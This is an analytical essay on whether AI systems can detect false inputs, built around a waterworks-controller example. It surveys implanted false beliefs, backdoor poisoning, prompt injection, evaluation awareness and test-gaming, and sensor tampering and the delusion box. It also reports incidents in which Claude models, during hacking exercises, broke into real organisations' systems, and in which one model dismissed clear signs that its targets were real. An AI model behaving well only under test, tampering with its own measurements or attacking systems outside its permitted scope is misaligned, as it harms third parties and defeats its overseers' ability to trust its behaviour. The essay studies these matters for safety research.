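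A model trained on text can meet the first condition indirectly, because people who deal with the world wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they belong to a chain of testimony that leads back to someone who has. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat the language model as one more link in that chain. For the second condition, they rely mainly on the stage of training in which human raters score answers partly for truthfulness. They argue that because an answer's truth depends on the world, this training gives the model the function of representing the world accurately.

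The weak point is that raters reward what they believe to be true. If they share a mistake, training selects for it, and one could say that the model's job was always to match the raters' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that those opinions are about the world, and that a state can have a job it often fails at. Prey animals, for example, regularly react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator. This answer is enough to defend reference, but it doesn't show that the model's beliefs are accurate.

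Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model trained on rich sensory recordings would have an advantage over a text model, but only one of degree. Suppose implants recorded everything that millions of people saw, heard and did, and engineers trained a model to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The model would have far richer data than a text model but would still only be predicting records of other people's dealings with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that some models with access to images or robot bodies do worse than text models by their test. Nothing obviously gives CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, the job of getting the world right. In SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never train the language model, so the body contributes nothing to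 what the model's words refer to.

The verdict on CLIP is hard to reconcile with their tentative suggestion that a model trained only to predict moves in a board game may acquire the further job of tracking the board, since that is the best way to predict the moves. For the same reason, matching thousands of pictures of dogs with the right captions might give CLIP the job of tracking dogs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, return to robots in light of newer models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training includes images, the robot's bodily states and sequences of actions. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help the robot act successfully, so Coelho Mollo and Millière are more willing to say that the body matters in this case.

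Wojciech Kryszak objects to this account in a comment on that post. He points out that engineers also tune an ordinary feedback controller, such as one that keeps a tank at a set level, so that its internal states guide it to success. If tuning is enough for reference, the controller's states refer too. A defender could accept this, because Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a system with meaningful states understands anything. But *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what a language model gains from referential grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

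In the waterworks example, reference makes it possible for the system to have a false belief about the tank. The system must be able to have false beliefs to be deceived, but that ability doesn't help it avoid deception.

### Brains in vats and controllers raised in simulators

If reference depends on history, a mind with an unusual history may be thinking about unusual things. Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that a brain that had always been in a vat, with a computer supplying its experiences, could not correctly think that it was a brain in a vat. Its word "vat" has never had any connection with real vats. If the word refers to anything, it refers to whatever in the computer's program produces its experiences of vats, and the brain isn't inside one of those. David Chalmers argued in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) that someone who has always lived in a simulation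 has mostly true beliefs about tables and trees, which are real things made of computation, and is ignorant only of what underlies them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment that comes close to this situation. Hill and colleagues (2020) trained an agent inside a virtual room. When the agent looked at an unfamiliar object, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax", and then had to follow instructions such as picking up the dax. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's word "dax" refers, but it refers to an object in the virtual room.

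Suppose engineers train a waterworks controller entirely in a simulator. On Putnam's view, its state for "the tank is clean" is about a pollution variable in the program, so when that variable is low, the belief is true and nobody has deceived the controller. If the engineers then connect it to a real plant, it is unclear when the same state starts to be about water. A language model tested in the same simulator got its concept of water from people who drink it, so a simulated spill that does not deceive the controller can still give the model a false belief about real water.

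Neither philosopher's argument applies to the AI on the night of the attack, because both are about minds whose whole lives have been artificial. The AI learned what its readings meant from real water. Like the person whom the demon starts deceiving at thirty, it has thoughts about the real world that are now false.

### The case for sensors

Some people hold that a system needs sensors and a tested model of the physical world before it can reject falsehood. The best-known researcher near this position is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in 2025 to start AMI Labs. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he says that "intelligence cannot appear without some grounding in some reality." AMI Labs has made this its founding belief, stating that "real intelligence does not start in language. It starts in the world." In a talk transcribed in Language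 Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun calls for systems that "learn world models from sensory input" and are safe by design, which he contrasts with fine-tuning language models to make them safe.

On safety, LeCun argues that a system with a world model can plan by predicting the result of each possible action and choosing one whose predicted result meets its objectives and safety constraints. At an event reported by Brown University (2026), he said that acting without such predictions is a bad idea and "might be dangerous." He also argues that video is a richer source than text. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he estimates that the public text on the internet totals roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much data as reaches a child's visual cortex in four years. A child awake for eleven hours a day has about 58 million waking seconds in four years, so the comparison implies about 1.7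 million bytes a second.

Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs, similarly writes in an essay quoted by Fortune (2026) that language models learn the statistics of text, while world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time."

These statements are about intelligence and safe action, not about whether a system without sensors can detect lies. LeCun doesn't insist on physical sensors either, since he allows that the reality a system is grounded in could be simulated. The strong position adds the claim that contact with the physical world is what lets a system notice that an input is false. The number of bytes that sensors deliver doesn't support this claim, because a compromised camera delivers as many as an uncompromised one.

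A participant in an online discussion of alignment proposed a less ambitious engineering version of the idea, which surrounds the AI with fixed software it can't edit. If the inputs leave the range the AI was trained on, or the AI performs badly, this software hands control to simpler systems that shut the machine down. The participant compared the approach to self-driving cars and to nuclear reactors designed to remain stable.

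A range check catches broken sensors and clumsy forgeries, but an attacker who replays genuine data will pass any test of whether the data look normal. Suppose the contamination readings in training ran from 0.1 to 0.4. A real spill sends the live reading to 6, and the software shuts the plant, though the AI would have closed the valve anyway. On the night of the attack, the replayed reading is 0.2, well inside the range, so the software does nothing.

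### Sensors, interventions and letters

Extra physical sensors, like any second check, make an attack harder only if the attacker has to defeat them separately. The AI gains more from being able to act and see whether the world responds as expected, as in the chlorine test.

An AI can do this without any sensors of its own. A language model that communicates only in text could ask a technician for a sample from tank 2, then compare the reply with the log. Because the technician takes and examines the sample, the water can affect the reply. The technician could lie, but a probe reading could also be faked. The strong position is therefore wrong that the system needs sensors, though right that it needs some channel through which tonight's water can affect what it receives.

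How much an AI needs a sensor depends on the falsehood. If someone tells the AI that arsenic is harmless, it can reject the claim using text that people wrote years ago. If someone tells it that tank 2 is clean tonight, old text can't settle the matter, because the tank's condition tonight had no influence on that text.

General falsehoods are easier to detect from text than the example of an octopus shuffling signals suggests, because a lie has to be consistent with many other records. Suppose a supplier wants to deny delivering a batch of contaminated chemicals and must alter every record that mentions it, with a 10% chance of overlooking each one. With six records, the supplier has a 53% chance of leaving no contradiction (0.9^6). With 50 records, the chance is about 0.5%. This calculation assumes that overlooking one record doesn't change the chance of overlooking another. If all 50 records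 are copies of one file, altering that file may be enough.

Cross-checking also requires the model to distinguish how things are from what people say about them. In another online discussion, a participant argued that training on text encourages this, and gave the example of a story in which children expect to find cookies in the kitchen, but their father has already eaten them. A model that predicted text by averaging the characters' beliefs would wrongly have the children find cookies. It does better if it tracks what is in the kitchen separately from what anyone believes is there. The participant added that a model could learn a new reality for every story, but that this would be much harder than keeping one reality and encoding each fiction as a small set of differences from it. In most fantasy novels, for example, water is still wet and fire still burns.

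The argument makes it plausible that a good predictor has something like a concept of reality. Another participant doubted that a model would store truths in a way that is easy to distinguish from common beliefs, since it must also predict Catholic theology and vampire stories, each with its own settled facts. The cookie story is also limited because its narrator tells the reader what happened to the cookies. A model that receives a forged maintenance report has no such narrator. It may have learned that reports can differ from reality and still be unable to determine whether this one does.

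### How good the models' worlds are

Experiments have found that models trained only on text contain more information about the world than Harnad's dictionary would suggest. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe several from 2021 to 2023. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a few colour names with the numerical codes that screens use to display them. It then produced good codes for names it had not been shown. Liétard and colleagues found that language models' representations of cities and countries contained enough information to predict map coordinates and shared borders better than chance. Larger models did better. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board that it used to predict legal moves.

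Coelho Mollo and Millière warn against treating a structural match as proof of reference, because some mapping is easy to find between almost any two sets of things. The results are better evidence about coherence than about reference. A model that tracks the Othello board can recognise that a reported move is impossible, which is a simple form of rejecting a false input.

Predicting well doesn't guarantee a coherent model, though. The language model that gave directions in Manhattan became unreliable when researchers closed 1% of the streets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model had learned the law behind its data. They trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best described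 its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends in a simple way on the masses and the distance between them. The formulas they recovered were nonsensical and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for predicting orbits but not forces. It was small and specially trained, so the result doesn't establish that the largest current models have the same defect.

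Coherence matters for detecting lies because a system tests a new claim against what it already believes. If its model of the plant allows water to flow both ways through a one-way valve, it will not flag a forged log that shows this happening.

Models trained on video have an advantage in judging physical events. Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos*, tested V-JEPA, which LeCun helped to develop at Meta. It learns by predicting an abstract summary of the hidden parts of videos rather than their pixels. The researchers gave it pairs of similar clips, one possible and one impossible, for example because an object vanished behind a screen. V-JEPA succeeded if the impossible clip departed further from its predictions than the possible one did. It succeeded on 98% of pairs in one benchmark but only 60% to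 70% in two others. The language models they tested, which could also take in video, did little better than chance.

This is good evidence for LeCun's view that video teaches physics that text-based models of the time had missed. V-JEPA would be useful against a forger who ignored physics. But a recording of clean water from last Tuesday breaks no physical law, so it should not raise V-JEPA's prediction error.

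### When a grounded system should check

An AI can use a good world model to rule out claims that can't be true, and a causal link to test some of those that could be. Neither is enough to determine whether a test is worth the effort, which also depends on how common fakes are. In a town where 1% of clean-looking readings are fakes, the independent check on the main reading raises the AI's expected value from 0 to 0.89, so the check is worth running if doing so uses up less than 0.89 of that value. In a town where only 0.1% are fakes, the AI's expected value is about 0.90 if it releases without the check and 0.99 with it, so the check adds only 0.09.

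If sending out the technician costs 0.2, the AI in the first town should do it and the AI in the second should not, even if they have identical sensors, world models and concepts of water. To choose well, they also need to estimate how often people try to deceive them, which they can't do from the water alone, and to care what happens to the town.

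## How current models handle false information and staged settings

The replay attack gave the waterworks AI one false belief on one night. A language model in the same job could already have false beliefs from training, pick up more from the documents it reads, and mistake a real emergency for a drill. Researchers have measured each of these weaknesses to some degree, mostly in models smaller or older than the best ones now in use.

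### False facts in the training text

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has studied how to give a model false beliefs on purpose for protective aims, such as replacing its knowledge of dangerous subjects with plausible errors or setting traps that would expose a misaligned model. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, began with a detailed description of a world in which some false claim was true, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F (the usual advice is 350°F). A language model then wrote many varied documents set in that world and revised them to be more realistic. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 of these documents, as though they were ordinary web text, and ran the same tests on models from other companies. They counted a model as believing a claim if it behaved consistently with the claim in a wide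 range of contexts.

The models readily accepted invented events, such as twelve nations bidding for the 2034 World Cup when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. They accepted claims that contradicted basic knowledge less readily. In the strictest test, the researchers described both the true and the false version to the model and asked it to reason about which was more likely. The less plausible the false version was, the less often the model chose it. After training on documents which stated that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, Haiku used the cube to solve a physics problem. When shown that law next to the correct inverse-square law, it identified the cube law as wrong.

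It is hard to say which law Haiku believed. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of these results, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. A model's answer to a direct question may therefore not reveal what it will assume while operating a valve.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model holds implanted beliefs. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they tried stating it in the prompt, editing the model's internal settings directly and training the model on documents. They then checked whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should expect a bakery to spend more on maintaining its ovens.

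Direct editing mostly failed. Prompting and training both got the model to use the claims, but only beliefs from training held up when challenged. In one test, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions, and the trained model often argued back with details from the invented world. In another, the researchers told the trained model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, but its belief in the claims fell only slightly.

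The researchers also implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones, and tested each probe on a subject that was not in its training data.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the belief survive challenges? | Did the probes identify it as false? |
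|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Event before the data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less reliably | Yes |

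A probe may be able to pick out a false claim even if the model believes it. For example, the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text, and the probe could be detecting a trace of that difference.

The pattern fits the earlier point that a system detects lies by comparing them with the rest of what it knows. Much of what a model has read depends on the law of gravity, including the length of the year and the height of the tides, but little depends on whether Indonesia withdrew an application. Coherence therefore protects a model's general knowledge much better than its knowledge of particular, unremarkable events.

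Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions in its knowledge. Its belief in the claims hardly changed as its reasoning grew to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments). Unlike the models in Heng's test with the hidden event, Qwen had plenty of true knowledge that conflicted with at least some of the claims, so it missed falsehoods it could have detected. The researchers suspect that training in reasoning does not reward models for questioning what they already firmly believe.

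It is unclear whether more capable models will be harder to fool in this way. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models took on false beliefs at least as deeply as smaller ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, think more capable models might resist because they have stronger prior knowledge and are better at noticing conflicts with it. Their experiments used models with 7 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable settings inside a model), which are too small to answer the question.

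Training a model on false information can also damage beliefs that nobody meant to change. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model adjusted related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept the control beliefs more stable but didn't always adjust the related ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including an invented "Ondari River". Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling the real things from the fictional ones.

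Outsiders can also plant text in the data that developers collect from the web. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a hidden trigger phrase. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones trained on far more clean text.

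But a trigger is different from a false belief. So few documents may have been enough because nothing else in the training data contradicted the link between a meaningless phrase and gibberish. The experiments with 40,000 documents don't show the smallest number that could make a model misjudge a pesticide either, because they were designed to make the belief as strong as possible.

### Instructions and data in one stream

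A model can also encounter false information while it is working. The software around it joins everything it needs for its next step into one long text, including the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, and whatever the model's tools return, such as a sensor log or a delivery note. Markers show where each part begins, but the same network processes all of it. A well-written conventional program keeps its commands separate from the data it handles, whereas a language model relies only on a learned tendency to treat some parts of the text as instructions and others as information.

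Suppose a supplier's delivery note contains a line ordering the reader to open the valve. Security researchers call a planted instruction like this a prompt injection. The AI can handle it correctly without knowing anything about the water, because suppliers have no authority over the valve. A false laboratory result in the same note is harder to handle. The AI has good reason to use suppliers' laboratory results, and a rule about who may give orders won't help it detect a false result.

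An attacker can also try many times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planted instruction works 1% of the time and that the attacker hides one in each of 100 documents. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). A failure rate that seems low enough for a chatbot could be unacceptable for an AI that reads thousands of documents a week and controls a valve.

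Developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than text from a web page or a file. This protects the model against strangers, but not against false statements from the operator.

Researchers have tested what models do with false statements in the system prompt. Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 highly convincing prompts for each false claim and used the one that worked best. Llama then relied on the claim in its work, but often abandoned it when the other model argued against it. Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in a labelled part of Qwen3-8B's system prompt. In one test, the model acted on the false fact in 30% of its responses, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8% of responses. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words produced terms like "false" and "wrong" more often when the prompt contained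 a false fact.

This is fairly good behaviour for a small model. The model did not treat the claim as its own knowledge, and a user who reads "according to the information provided" knows what to check. But a developer who wants to stage a convincing test would prefer a model that accepts the prompt as true.

Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a model to believe facts stated in a labelled part of its prompt. They trained it on documents about false facts, with each fact stated in that part of the prompt before the document, and then gave it false facts it had never seen. On simple questions, the share of responses that relied on the false fact without naming its source rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after training on 10,000. The internal signs of disbelief largely disappeared. The new beliefs were still weaker under pressure than those from training on a single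 fact, and the most implausible claims remained hard to implant.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to penalise the model for mentioning the prompt as a source, including in its written reasoning. The model did so less often, but they warn that this training could teach a model to hide where a claim came from without making it believe the claim more strongly. They present the whole method as a research tool, not as one for models in public use.

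### Recognising a test

A staged emergency is less informative if the model recognises it as a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one random test transcript and one random real transcript, it has an 83% chance of rating the test as more test-like. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

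A model with that ability could still be wrong most of the time when it suspects a test. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a test, and the model recognizes 80% of tests but also mistakes 20% of real cases for tests. For every test it recognizes, it will mistake about 250 real cases for tests. If it were less careful whenever it suspected a test, real users would suffer most of the consequences.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can grow during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported that this evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. Such measures usually rely on what a model writes in its reasoning, so they can miss awareness that the model doesn't mention.

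A model that notices it is being tested has simply formed a true belief about its situation. This becomes a problem for the testers if the model then behaves differently. It also matters whether the model can tell when something presented as a test is real.

### Three breaches that began as exercises

Several Claude models had to make that judgement in 2026, and most of them got it wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of the company's old test records, which followed OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found that Claude had broken into real systems in six of the 141,006 test runs in which it could have reached the internet. The systems belonged to three organisations, and the earliest incident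 was in April.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The claim about internet access was false, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines connected. The models had received their normal safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds for public use.

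Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. The exercise's fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the practice target, it found the real company, assumed it was the intended one and broke in. It took login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real, but it never stopped the attack for that reason.

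Anthropic says that when a model recognised a system as real and carried on, it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But in its more detailed account, Anthropic attributes this reasoning to only two of the four runs and doesn't explain what the model was thinking in the other two, where it would matter most. If the model knew in those runs that it was attacking an outsider and didn't believe this was allowed, a false belief about the simulation can't excuse the attack.

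Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry as part of an attack. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it obtained there to get further into that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, it had written in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay," but it then decided it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the genuine digital certificates securing its connections, and it took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that the environment was staged. When automated scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

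The third model, an internal research version, assumed everything it could reach was simulated. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the compromised machine was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to.

The models therefore did believe at first that their targets were simulated, and Anthropic had given them a reason to. Anthropic also points out that exercises often include realistic details, so realism isn't clear evidence that a target is real. But evidence can outweigh a strong starting assumption. Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account on the registry, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several times to get money for a phone number and failed, then found a free email provider that didn't require one. Suppose it initially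 put the chance of being on the real internet at 0.1%, and that these difficulties were 100 times more likely there than in an exercise. The chance should then have risen to about 9%, which is above the 1% at which the waterworks AI would keep its valve shut.

Mythos 5 had access to signs that its targets were real and explained them away, so its failure differed from being fooled by a perfect replay. Its values also look better than its actions, since it recognised that a real attack would be wrong. But it concluded on weak evidence that the targets weren't real, and that conclusion allowed it to finish its task. A person who cared a great deal about not harming strangers would have looked harder for evidence before deciding that no real people were involved. Anthropic concedes that the model went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

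Anthropic concludes that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on the model's understanding of its situation. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and it found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. This reading fits the two runs in which Opus 4.7 misread the rules of the exercise, and it fits the third model best. Anthropic stands to benefit from this reading, and it was arranging for METR, an independent evaluator, to review the full transcripts. It also notes that only the newest model stopped, which is encouraging, but warns that three unplanned incidents on different tasks are not a controlled comparison.

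### What a passed test can establish

Suppose one model behaves well everywhere, and another behaves well only when it sees a clue that it is being tested. If every test contains such a clue, both models will pass every test. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a theorem based on this idea in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. The theorem assumes that testers see only behaviour, in a finite set of situations, and that a model can respond to clues about whether it is in a test. It also assumes that two possible models act identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. The test results then have the same probabilities for both models, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart.

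The proof is short because the assumptions contain most of the conclusion. It reverses the roles in the argument from indistinguishability, so that the tester is the one who can't tell two situations apart. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. The theorem doesn't establish that models which behave well only in tests are common, or that ordinary training produces them.

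A simulation by Santos-Grueiro shows how large the hidden difference could be. Two agents had to cross a grid without stepping in lava, and the safe path had visible guardrails in every test layout. One agent always avoided lava, while the other took a risky shortcut when there were few guardrails. In 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the risky agent 0.008%. When half the layouts lacked guardrails, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the risky agent 48%. To expose the difference, the test needed a few episodes without guardrails rather than more episodes with them.

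Santos-Grueiro also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to show this kind of split behaviour. It learned to output a label meaning "refuse" when its system prompt described an evaluation, and a label meaning "comply" when the prompt described real use. With the exact wording from training, it chose correctly on every new question. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the prompts, the model was correct in only 459 of 2,880 cases. In two thirds of the cases it output neither label, and in nearly all the rest it output the "refuse" label, whether the prompt described an evaluation or real use.

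This shows that such a model can exist if someone deliberately makes one, but this model only chose between two labels. It also seems to have learned to recognise a phrase rather than the idea of being tested. Testers could catch a model like that by rewording their prompts, but they could not count on catching one that understood what a test is.

Passing tests is still informative, because it rules out models that misbehave openly. Suppose that out of 100 models a company might have trained, 60 behave well everywhere, 37 misbehave even in tests and 3 behave well only in tests. Before testing, the company has a 60% chance of having a good model. If its model passes, that chance rises to 60 in 63, or about 95%. But the chance that the model behaves well only in tests also rises, from 3% to almost 5%, and more tests of the same kind can't reduce it.

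Testers cannot stage every situation that matters. In an extreme example from Christiano, a model behaves well until it sees the factors of a certain enormous number. Anyone could check the factors by multiplying them, but nobody today can find them, so testers cannot show them to the model.

### Undetectable tests and knowledge of reality

Removing the clues that distinguish tests from real use can narrow the gap in how a model behaves between the two. Suppose a clue correctly indicates 90% of the time whether the model is in a test, and the model behaves well only when the clue points to a test. The model will behave well in 90% of tests and 10% of real cases, a gap of 80 percentage points. If the clue is right only 60% of the time, the gap shrinks to 20 points, and if there is no clue, the gap disappears.

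Santos-Grueiro proves a general limit of this kind. The gap can be at most √(2*I), where *I* is the amount of information, in natural-logarithm units, that the model's observations carry about whether it is in a test. For a clue that is right 60% of the time, *I* is about 0.02, so the gap can be at most about 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

The limit also applies to desirable differences in behaviour. A model should attack the practice machine in a hacking exercise but leave a hospital's server alone. If its only clue is right 60% of the time, its refusal rate can be at most 20 percentage points higher for real targets than for practice ones. Making a test harder to recognise also makes it harder for the model to tell when it is no longer being tested. Testers want a model that can't tell a staged contamination from a real one, but such a model can't know when its actions affect people's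 water, which the town wants it to know.

The conflict is mild for the waterworks. The AI should shut the valve in both a drill and a real emergency, so its developers can train it to act the same way whether or not it believes the situation is real. A test would then still be useful if the AI suspected it was one, and the AI would be less likely to dismiss a real spill as a drill. However, it would sometimes cut off the water in response to a fake emergency.

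The same training doesn't work directly for hacking exercises, because there the right action depends on the target. A model that treated every target as a stranger's property would never attempt the exercise. But a model that attacked only machines on a list the testers had approved could do the exercise without working out whether anything else, including the internet, was real. Anthropic had set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. An attacker who could forge the list could still misdirect the model, so the list would need better protection than the other text the model reads.

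Developers would also find it hard to confirm that this training had worked. A model might learn to act consistently only in settings like those it trained in, and by Santos-Grueiro's argument, a test that resembled the training would not reveal this. Developers would need to test the model in settings unlike any it had encountered in training.

Some researchers instead want to make the model believe that a test is real. Training on synthetic documents could in principle convince a copy of the model that it is already in public use. Sutradhar and Roger tried a simpler version by putting such claims in the labelled part of their small model's prompt. In these early trials, this had no clear advantage over putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt. Even if the method worked, researchers would be testing a copy with altered beliefs. That copy may not behave like the original, because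 training on false information affects a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones.

Anthropic's method may also make models distrust their developers. In an online discussion of it, one critic argued that a model has to put up with lies from the web and from users, but that its developers' training is the closest thing it has to a trusted source. If developers lie there too, the model may come to doubt everything they tell it, including true statements about when its actions are real. A defender replied that developers could disclose that they use the method without revealing which beliefs are false, and could restrict it to research models. He admitted that a model in public use might suspect it was a research model, in which case the distrust would spread to those models. That seems a serious drawback, because people may need the AI to believe them when they say an emergency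 is real.

Examining a model's internal activity could help testers without deceiving the model. Santos-Grueiro concludes that testers would need more than inputs and outputs to distinguish models that behave identically in tests. The probes that exposed implanted technical errors are an early source of such information, although they missed the most plausible invented events. Another participant in the online discussion suggested a stricter check on whether a model really believes what it has learned. Researchers would teach it 100 false facts, train it to identify 50 of them as false and then test whether it could identify the rest. If it could, some part of the model probably still represented the truth. There is no equivalent check yet for whether a model would behave well outside a test.

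Developers can resolve part of the conflict by separating tests of what a model can do from tests of what it chooses to do. They have reason to hide the second kind. The exercises in the July disclosure measured hacking ability, and Claude knew it was taking part in one. Cutting the connection would have prevented the breaches, and an accurate description of which machines Claude was allowed to attack very probably would have too. Making the exercise harder to recognise would not have prevented them.

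## Goals about the world and goals about sensor readings

Most of the Claude models that broke into real systems had a false belief about where they were. A system can also recognize that an input is false and disregard this, because its goal is about the input itself.

Suppose the waterworks AI has two options. It can treat the water in the tank, which raises the true purity to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sensor will then read 0.9. Or it can leave the tank at 0.2 and dip the sensor in a jug of bottled water, which gives a reading of 1.0. An AI with a world-directed goal, meaning a goal about latent states such as the purity of the water, treats the tank, because that gives a purity of 0.9 rather than 0.2. An AI whose goal is a high reading dips the sensor, because that gives a reading of 1.0 rather than 0.9. This second AI is not deceived, because it put the sensor in the jug itself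 and knows the reading has nothing to do with the tank. Its action is sensor tampering, which means making measurements look good without achieving what they are there to measure.

A more accurate world model can make the second AI worse for the town. Suppose the AI is unsure whether the sensor works outside the tank, and thinks dipping the sensor has an 80% chance of giving 1.0 and a 20% chance of giving 0. It treats the water, because dipping is worth 0.8 to it and treatment is worth 0.9. Then it reads the sensor's manual and correctly raises the 80% to 95%. Dipping is now worth 0.95, so it dips the sensor, which leaves the town's water at 0.2 instead of 0.9.

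### The same mistake with two different goals

Now suppose someone has swapped the labels on the treatment chemical and the bottled water, and the sensor reads 0 when placed in the chemical.

| | Cares about the water | Cares about the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the truth about the labels | Treats the tank. Purity 0.9, reading 0.9 | Dips the sensor in bottled water. Purity 0.2, reading 1.0 |
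| Believes the swapped labels | Pours bottled water into the tank. Purity and reading stay at about 0.2 | Dips the sensor in the treatment chemical. Purity 0.2, reading 0 |

If a technician corrects the labels, the AI that cares about the water raises the purity from 0.2 to 0.9. The AI that cares about the reading does not change the purity, but the display goes from 0 to 1.0, so the staff lose their only sign that something is wrong. True beliefs help the town only if the AI already cares about the water. This is good evidence for the separateness claim.

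An agent with a sensible goal about the world can still do terrible damage without any tampering if its model of the world is false enough. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would rewrite their own inputs if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent gives the box a small program, which the box applies to the next observation before the agent receives it. The program can leave the observation unchanged or replace it with anything the agent chooses.

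The first is a reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to output a reward of 1 for ever. If it isn't sure that the box exists, it has to weigh the chance. Let *P* be its probability that there is a box and *r* the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Trying the box is worth at least *P*. Honest work is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even on the generous assumption that it would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

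*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

The threshold is about 91% if honest work earns 0.9, as treating the water does, and about 67% if honest work earns 0.5. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be sure enough of the box.

A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. If real success takes five steps and the box can fake the observations in one, the agent uses the box once *P* exceeds 2^(1−5), or about 6%. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, so it uses the box to produce something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros.

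Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, avoids constant use of the box. It tries to rule out as many theories of its environment as possible, and observations it wrote itself can't rule any out. Ring and Orseau describe these results as statements with arguments, not theorems with proofs. The knowledge-seeking agent isn't what a town needs either, because it has no preference for clean water and might pollute the tank to see what happened.

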